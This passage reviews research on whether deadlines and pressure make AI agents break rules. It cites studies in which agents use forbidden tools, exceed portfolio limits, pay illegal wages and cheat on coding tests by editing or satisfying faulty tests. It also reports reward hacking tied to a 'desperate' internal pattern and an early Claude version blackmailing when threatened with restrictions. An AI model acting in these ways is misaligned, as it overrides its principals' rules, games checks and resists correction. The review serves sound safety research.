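|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | not tested | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | not tested | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 55.8% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 4.6 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o's failure rate, for example, rose from 29 to 46 percent of the checks. The reasoning scores suggest that the smallest model mostly made errors, while the larger ones committed violations by overriding rules they had identified. Three annotators also scored 300 of the cases, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 92 percent.

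Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning makes the decline in compliance worse, but their figures support this only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had the largest drops, but they also started with the highest compliance, and both still followed more rules under high pressure than any other model. GPT-4o lost 23 percent of its starting compliance, and the much weaker Qwen3-8B lost 24 percent. If reasoning were the cause, telling agents to criticise their own plans before acting should have helped or harmed them, but it made little difference. It widened GPT-4o's drop from 16.6 to 18.0 points and narrowed Qwen3-32B's from 13.0 to 12.2.

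The proposed remedy, *pressure isolation*, divides the agent's work between two model calls. The first condenses the user's messages and the error reports into a plain statement of the goal and the current situation. The second makes the plan from that statement alone. This helped Gemini 2.5 Pro noticeably and GPT-4o hardly at all. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between low and high pressure shrank by 8.3 points, but 5.7 of those points came from the model following fewer rules under low pressure. The summary also leaves out the long list of failed attempts, so even Gemini's improvement might come from a shorter, clearer text rather than from the missing urgency.

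These experiments do not isolate the effect of time. The high-pressure cases combined urgency, high stakes and failing tools, and some tasks were impossible within the rules. In one pair of cases, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a flight, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the instructions stressed the urgency, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". Without that emphasis, it explained that no permitted route existed. The deadline was the same in both cases, so the emphasis made the difference. In a medical pair, the situation also changed, from a child with a fever and a sore throat in the low-pressure case to an isolated patient whose condition was getting worse in the high-pressure one.

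### Time pressure in PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested time pressure separately from five other kinds of pressure. Its 979 scenarios involved cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that spread or protect themselves. In each, the agent was given a task, a safe tool, a forbidden tool, and instructions that described the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error.

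The agent first had up to 12 turns without any pressure. The experimenters then sent up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, each followed by up to 12 more turns. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out. On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of runs without pressure messages and 46.4 percent of runs with messages about time. The averages for other kinds of pressure ranged from 42.8 percent for offers of power to 49.0 percent for financial trouble, so time pressure was about as effective as the others.

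The "time" messages changed more than the deadline. As the deadline moved from over six months away to less than an hour, they also described worse consequences of delay, greater urgency, more resources and closer monitoring. The messages only stated a deadline, and each one actually gave the agent more turns. The safe tool never worked, so no agent could finish within the rules, whatever the deadline.

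The agents under pressure also had 13 rounds in which they could use the forbidden tool, while the agents without pressure had one. If a model has the same chance *p* of using the tool in every round, its chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^13. The third column below shows the result when *p* is the model's rate without pressure.

| Model | One round, no pressure | Same chance over 13 rounds | 13 rounds, time pressure |
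|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 80.2% |

The third column is an upper limit on the effect of repetition alone, because a model that resists once in a scenario will probably resist there again. Gemini 2.0 Flash far exceeded its limit, so the messages must have affected it. For the other three models, repetition could explain the whole increase.

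The timing suggests that explanation doesn't account for the whole effect. Across the six kinds of pressure, GPT-4o used the forbidden tool more than twice as often in the round after the first pressure message as in the round before it. But any message might cause such an increase, since an agent may take a second request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Testing a neutral message, such as "please continue", would have shown how much of the effect came from the pressure.

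When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, more than 99 percent of the answers were no. However, the question itself draws attention to the rule, so the answers do not prove that the agents were taking the rule into account when they acted. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised its average use across all kinds of pressure from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, even though the warning about it stayed in the instructions.

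### Agents break rules without deadlines too

A violation can be blamed on a deadline only if the agent would have followed the rule with more time. Ling, Han and Wang (2026) provide a baseline in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, using simulated economies where agents traded shares, set wages and prices, and advised customers. In 258 of the cases, the agent had a goal, such as a target return, but nobody asked or pressed it to break a rule. The eight models still broke a rule in 10.1 to 29.5 percent of their actions.

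In one group of these cases, the agent managed a portfolio with a limit on the share it could put into any single asset. When given only a return target, two of the eight models exceeded the limit more than 90 percent of the time. All eight refused every time when a user openly asked them to exceed it. A request to break a rule draws the agent's attention to the rule, which a target does not mention.

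Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. In the portfolio and wage tasks, matched agents whose target stayed the same never broke the rule. Among the portfolio agents with rising targets, violations rose from zero to an average of 87.5 percent once no permitted trade could reach the target.

The wage task is more informative about tight targets. In the middle ten periods, the target was stricter than at the start but apparently still legal, and none of the eight models paid illegal wages. In the last ten, the target was a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320, and five models paid illegal wages. This suggests that, at least for these models and this rule, a target that can't be met legally matters more than one that is only demanding. A tight deadline could work differently from these financial targets because it also leaves less time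 for checking.

Conflicting instructions can lead agents to cheat even without a deadline. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while five other models cheated in 65 to 100 percent of theirs, mostly by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. The experimenters then told the agents that the specification took priority and that they could leave the test failing and report the conflict. After that, no agent cheated in 280 attempts. People who set deadlines could likewise tell agents which rules take priority over the deadline and that unfinished work is acceptable, but this may not work as well when following a rule takes extra time.

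In a separate part of the study, Ozer and Nti asked models what they would do in written dilemmas, some of which mentioned time pressure. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When told to imagine human impulses, they chose it in 64 of 700, and more often as the pressure grew. The pressure ranged from none, through time pressure, to a threat of shutdown, so the trend does not isolate the effect of time pressure. The answers also predicted behavior poorly. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 86 percent of its programming attempts.

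Real incidents so far provide little evidence about deadlines. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions of its model Claude into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around data restrictions that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. None of these categories involves a time limit, but some of the runs may have had step or time budgets, so hurry could still have played a part.

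### The missing experiment

None of these studies counts how often agents break rules when only the deadline changes and the rules can still be followed. Such an experiment could use the 40-step task with limits of 80, 60 and 44 steps, all of which leave enough room to follow the rules. A separate condition with a limit of 36 steps could show what changes when compliance becomes impossible. The instructions would state the limit in the same neutral words each time, show how many steps remained, and allow the agent to stop and report an unfinished job.

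The task should include one rule that takes extra steps to follow, such as running a full set of tests before installing new software, and one that takes none, such as choosing an approved supplier over an equally quick but forbidden one. Half the agents could get a reminder of each rule just before it applies.

| Explanation | The rule that takes steps | The rule that takes none | Effect of the reminder |
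|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fails to notice the rule | Broken more often as the limit tightens | Broken more often too | Removes most of the increase |
| The agent trades the rule for time | Broken more often, mainly at 44 steps | No change | Small |
| The deadline changes what the agent wants | Broken more often | Broken more often, though the agent has the rule in view | Small, unless it revives the neglected goal |

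Agents should skip the tests mainly when they are limited to 44 steps, because they have only four to spare and might fail after a single mistake. At 80 steps, they have 40 to spare and would gain almost nothing by skipping the tests. If agents broke the rules equally often at both limits, the goal would be more likely to be the cause than the step limit, as it was in the simulated economies. This comparison would not settle whether anything inside a language model could work in these three ways.

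The experimenters would have to count every run. If the software stops an agent before it reaches the tests, the agent has run out of steps rather than chosen to skip them, just as the Greek doctors ran out of time when their screens moved on. But leaving out unfinished runs would repeat the mistake of the cooperation experiments, which dropped slow people from only one group. Each run should be classed as finished by the rules, finished with a shortcut, reported by the agent as unfinished, or cut off by the software.

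It would also help to separate the effect of announcing a limit from the effect of enforcing it. Researchers could tell some agents about a 44-step limit that the software does not enforce, and enforce the limit on others without telling them. An agent that doesn't know about a limit cannot hurry because of it, so any difference between the groups would show how much the announcement matters.

Detecting a rise in violations from 10 to 15 percent would take about 700 runs at each limit, spread over many different tasks so that one odd task could not skew the result. That is far more than the 40 seminarians, but agents are cheaper to test. Ozer and Nti ran their first 600 programming attempts for $14.23, though longer tasks would cost more.

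## Which human mechanisms have a counterpart in AI agents

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence on whether a deadline could make an agent break rules is indirect. Every explanation of why people hurry depends on something in them, such as a stress response or a wish to be finished, and researchers can check whether anything in an agent has the same effect. The table gives a verdict on each mechanism, based mainly on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

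| Mechanism | What it needs in people | Nearest thing in an agent | Could a deadline set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention narrowing | Arousal and limited capacity | Early instructions lose influence as the text grows | Unlikely |
| Goal shielding | Commitment to one goal, which suppresses others | A rule the agent can recite but does not apply | Possible |
| Time-risk trade | A value on finishing and a cost of checking | Training that rewards finished tasks | Likely |
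| Felt urgency | An emotion that changes priorities | Internal patterns that represent desperation | Possible |
| Imitation | Colleagues who cut corners | Human text in which hurried people cut corners | Possible |

### Instructions that fade as the text grows

AI agents have no counterpart to adrenaline. At each step, an agent's language model processes the text in its *context window*, which holds its instructions, earlier output and tool results. Adding "you have ten minutes" to that text does not reduce the computation the model uses to process the rest.

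Agents have something like a limited capacity, because language models follow early instructions less reliably as the context grows. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes agents that steer a robot arm over hundreds of steps, each of which adds text or an image to the context. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the context holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the instruction to avoid the obstacle is near the beginning. The proposed system therefore stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the route before the arm moves.

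Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how well 12 models kept following rules during a scripted software investigation. Early in the conversation, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Some required something, such as an incident number in every response, and others banned something, such as bullet points. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed the ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, but it always included the incident number.

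Failures increased with the amount of text, but the number of turns had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.78). The content of the text also mattered. Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools to some conversations and, in two models, compared their effect with that of neutral filler of similar length. The content of the descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 percent of the harm they did.

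Gamage's explanation is that the policy file gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. That does not explain why the model kept following the requirements, which were in the same file as the bans. Perhaps the model could copy the incident number from its earlier responses, whereas obeying a ban left no text to copy.

Not every model shows this loss. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke the rules. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven other models on conversations of up to 12 turns and found almost no decline on average. The models both answered the question and kept to an earlier rule 90.9 percent of the time at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12.

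None of these studies involved a deadline. A deadline might even help an agent keep following early instructions, because an agent that finishes in fewer steps produces less text after them. When Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning tasks beyond 50 steps without adding urgency, agents followed fewer of the rules.

Jiang and Tang also tried stating the rules prominently and repeatedly, which should help an agent that has lost track of them. This raised Qwen3-32B's compliance by 6.5 points under low pressure and 8.1 points under high pressure, so the gap barely shrank. The reminders probably offset some forgetting at both levels of pressure, and most of the drop in compliance under high pressure had another cause. GPT-4o followed slightly fewer rules with the reminders.

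Agents can also fail to apply a rule that nobody has mentioned, again without time pressure. *NormAct* (2026) tested whether agents that plan physical actions respect unspoken social norms. In 779 of 1,650 trials without a hint, the agent reached its goal but broke the norm. Agents avoided private rooms in 0.7 percent of trials without a hint and in 71.3 percent of trials with a specific hint.

### Reciting a rule and breaking it

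Goal shielding would mean that a strongly stated task keeps an agent from applying a rule it still has. One way to look for this is to ask the agent to recite the rule it has just broken, which shows whether it has lost the rule or failed to apply it for some other reason.

Zhu and Yuan gave each model a lasting rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. They then made two copies of the conversation, asking the next question in one and asking the model to restate the rule in the other. In 88.6 percent of the cases where a model broke the rule, it could still restate it. The published percentages imply 79 failures, 47 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the figure is still 84.4 percent without that model.

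The models could usually still recall the rule when asked, but the question itself may have reminded them of it. Similarly, a nurse who forgets to clean her hands while setting up a drip could recite the hospital's policy if asked. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that failed to recall the rule during the task from one that recalled it but broke it in favor of another goal. Zhu and Yuan also did not vary how strongly they worded the task.

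Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) varied the pressure to finish in *Unfinished-Bench*. They gave 12 open models office tasks in which the agent could not both reach the goal and follow a rule. For example, an agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. In half the runs, the instructions told the agent not to leave the task unfinished. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software sent it back to work, up to six times.

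| Where the agent found the rule | Broke it, ordinary instructions | Broke it, told to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

A stronger goal therefore led to more violations. In 98.3 percent of the document-rule violations by agents told to finish, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. A suppressed goal should be hard to bring to mind, but these agents recalled the rule without being asked. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding it, which looks more like a trade-off than suppression.

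The agents read the internal document after the user's instructions, yet they broke the document's rule more often, so the fading of earlier instructions cannot explain these results either. The agents seem to have given a rule more weight when it came from the user.

Agents told to finish also worked longer, with a median of 41 tool calls per run instead of 22, which gave them more chances to break the rule. But half of the added violations came before the software had sent the agent back even once, so the extra rounds cannot explain those. When told to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0 percent of runs, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7 percent. No run had a deadline. No agent could complete its task within the rules, so the study does not show how a strongly worded goal affects agents that can.

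Goal shielding remains possible in AI agents because they can know a rule and still not apply it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that agents pursuing a performance target took actions that they later correctly judged unethical. The target may have kept the objection out of their planning, which would be shielding, or they may have considered the objection and overridden it. To test this, researchers could vary the strength of the goal, as Lee and colleagues did, and count how often agents mention the rule before acting. If agents mentioned it less when the goal was stronger, that would be good evidence of shielding.

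### Training that rewards finishing

The late mechanic's trade between time and risk can arise whenever a person or an agent has a reason to finish a task and a check makes finishing less likely. Developers may create both conditions for agents through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

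Suppose a grader gives one point for a finished task and never looks for skipped checks. If doing a check lowers the chance of finishing within the step limit from 90 to 85 percent, it lowers the average score by 0.05 points, so training will favour skipping it. If the grader instead catches one skipped check in five and deducts half a point each time, the average penalty for skipping is 0.1 points. That outweighs the 0.05 points gained, so training will favour doing the check. The agent need not calculate any of this, because training may leave it with a habit, much as a nurse's early shortcuts can become routine.

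In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes a model try to do what the grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

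| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader therefore changed behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. This is strong evidence that a model can come to value finishing because it believes a grader rewards it, even if finishing means breaking a promise. The last figure in the table is encouraging, because the same tendency made the late version much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A grader that reliably rewarded safety checks might make agents careful in the same way.

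Højmark and colleagues tested only half of the time-risk trade-off, because they measured the value the model placed on finishing but did not vary a deadline or the time a check takes. A model that breaks a promise to finish a task might still do every check when it has only four steps to spare. The versions they tested had no safety training, which might weaken the tendency to break promises or lead the model to show it only when it expects no penalty. They also observed the broken promises in only one line of models, on one kind of task.

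*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides evidence that agents respond to the cost of a violation. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required environmentally certified suppliers for large orders. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier when the prompt mentioned no fine. It chose one only 34 percent of the time when the prompt described a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit, and 100 percent of the time when the prompt described strict enforcement.

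The small fine equalled the saving, and the company would probably never pay it, so breaking the rule was profitable on average. When no fine was mentioned, the model may have acted as if the penalty would be worse. Five of the 12 models chose certified suppliers every time despite the small fine, so not every agent makes this calculation, but some clearly do. Agents that weigh money against a rule could probably weigh steps or minutes against one too.

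### Desperation and the end of the context window

Time pressure might also change an agent's priorities through something like an emotion. In people, a deadline can cause anxiety, and anxiety may push other goals aside. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion-like patterns inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is a *vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity that they could measure or artificially strengthen.

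Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors affect how often the model they studied *reward hacks*, meaning it exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. One of these vectors, "desperate", made the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

*What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an essay by Nicole Rust in The Transmitter, reports that the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude recognised that it had used much of its computing budget, and that the model then reasoned that it needed to be efficient. The pattern was also more likely to be active when the model cheated on impossible programming tasks, for instance by changing the tests. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the model cheated in situations where it normally would not. According to The Decoder, strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced the cheating. In some cases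 the model's reasoning looked methodical even while the "desperate" pattern was driving it to cheat.

This is the best evidence that something like felt urgency could change what an agent does. The task and rules stayed the same while only the internal pattern changed, which closely matches the idea that hurry changes what people want. But a pattern that causes cheating when researchers strengthen it may have little effect at the level a real deadline produces. In the budget example, the model only became more economical. A better test would cut an agent's budget, measure how much more it cheated, and see whether suppressing the "desperate" pattern removed the increase.

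The comparison with human emotion also has limits. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns track the emotion relevant to the current passage, although the model can refer back to earlier passages. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the patterns change Claude's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as human emotion does. If so, desperation would not narrow a model's attention, even if it led the model to cheat.

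Developers have seen Sonnet 4.5 hurry during ordinary work. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on long-running coding agents that the model began wrapping up too early when, by its own estimate, it was approaching the limit of its context window. Engineers called this "context anxiety". The AI company Cognition observed similar behavior (Fortune, 2025). The model cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room left, and it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained.

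To fix this, Cognition switched on a context window of a million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, and the shortcuts stopped. To the model, the window appeared far larger than the space it could use, so its belief about the limit, rather than the limit itself, seems to have caused the hurry. But this is a second-hand report of an engineering fix, without published counts of shortcuts.

The behaviour is not a fixed feature of language models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it was gone when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in the same system. Even in Sonnet 4.5, the behaviour may not have been emotional. An agent that expects the software to cut it off has a good reason to finish early. If it misjudged when that would happen, it could take risks to save time and look the same as an agent reacting emotionally.

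The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* compares announced and enforced limits in an informal test of Sonnet 4.5. In some runs, the author told the model it had about 500 tokens left when it had 8,000. Its plans became about 35 percent shorter relative to its code, but all 50 answers met the requirements. In other runs, the author enforced a 250-token limit without mentioning it. This cut off 82 percent of the answers, and only 56 percent were correct.

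Announcing the limit changed how the model worked but did not make its work careless, which is evidence against a simple link between believing there is a shortage and doing bad work. But the test was small, and even with no failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7 percent. The tasks were also short and could be done well in little space, so there was less reason to cut corners than there would be for an agent hours into a large project.

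### Copying how people behave in a hurry

Language models first learn by predicting human text, in which people who are late often take shortcuts. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents desperation will predict the story better. Later training teaches the model to write as an AI assistant, but the model still draws on what it learned about people. An agent with a deadline might therefore behave like a hurried person because that is how such stories usually go, even when it has plenty of steps left and gains nothing by hurrying.

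This could explain why urgent wording changed how the negotiating and travel-planning agents behaved, and why models chose more shortcuts when Ozer and Nti told them to imagine human impulses. But an urgent tone also indicates what the user cares about, so an agent that simply acts to please the user would respond to it too.

Researchers could test for imitation by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They could train one copy of a model on invented stories in which hurried professionals skip checks, and another on stories in which equally hurried professionals complete them. Both copies would then get the same tight but achievable deadline. If the first copy skipped more checks than the second, imitation could produce the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues left descriptions of how AI models behave out of their documents because a model might have copied the behaviour described.

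An agent that copies hurried people would be expected to break rules sometimes when its instructions sound urgent, even if the time limit is generous, unlike an agent that breaks rules to save time.

### Where agents differ from hurried workers

Agents have some advantages over people under pressure, such as not getting tired. An agent can start its thousandth task in the same condition as its first. A long conversation can affect an agent somewhat as a long shift affects a nurse, but developers can end the conversation at any point. Anthropic's engineers dealt with context anxiety by starting a fresh agent with a written handover of the work so far. As with handovers between mechanics, the document has to include the rules that still apply, or the new agent will not know them.

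A second agent can also review the work without delaying a colleague or keeping anyone late at work. But Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that a separate checking agent was at first little better. It identified real problems but then found reasons to approve the work anyway, until an engineer had revised its instructions several times. In one comparison, the full system of planner, builder and checker cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. In preliminary tests by Jiang and Tang, checking an agent's plan against the rules before it acted improved results by only 3.2 percent.

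An agent has no wages to lose and no family to support, so it lacks one of the main reasons people hide a delay. If a developer tells it that stopping is acceptable, it can stop without risking a career. But training may have given it a substitute for the fear of dismissal. The Transmitter reports that in a test of an early, unreleased version of Claude, threats to restrict the model's capabilities activated the "desperate" pattern and led to blackmail.

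The main disadvantage of AI agents is that many are copies of one another. Beck and colleagues found large differences between students in how readily they took shortcuts, so a deadline that tempts some workers will not tempt others. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model has less of this variety. Suppose a human mechanic skips 10 percent of her checks and an inspector independently skips 10 percent of his. Both will miss the same item 1 percent of the time. If the inspector is a copy of the mechanic and skips the same checks, both will miss it 10 percent of the time. Real copies vary somewhat because their output is partly random, so the figure would usually be between 1 and 10 percent.

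Using a different company's model as the inspector may not restore variety in behavior. Okamoto and colleagues tested 12 models from 11 developers. In one condition, a user stressed an urgent deadline, and the prompt mentioned an environmental regulation without telling the agent to follow it. The prompt also described a small fine and unlikely audits. Ten of the models never chose a certified supplier in this condition, and the other two did so 8 and 9 percent of the time.

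Urgency alone explains less of the models' shared failure than that result suggests. Under the same weak enforcement but without the deadline, Grok 4.1 Fast chose certified suppliers 8 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10 percent. Certified suppliers also took at least seven days to deliver, compared with two or three for the others, so a buyer with a deadline had a practical reason to avoid them. The models may have made the same choice because they all faced this tradeoff.

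When the prompt ordered the agent to obey the law whatever the user asked, Qwen 3.5 Flash chose certified suppliers every time despite the deadline, while the other 11 models did so between 0 and 45 percent of the time. A company could therefore gain some protection by checking its agents with a model that follows rules they break under time pressure, but it would have to test that model under a deadline.
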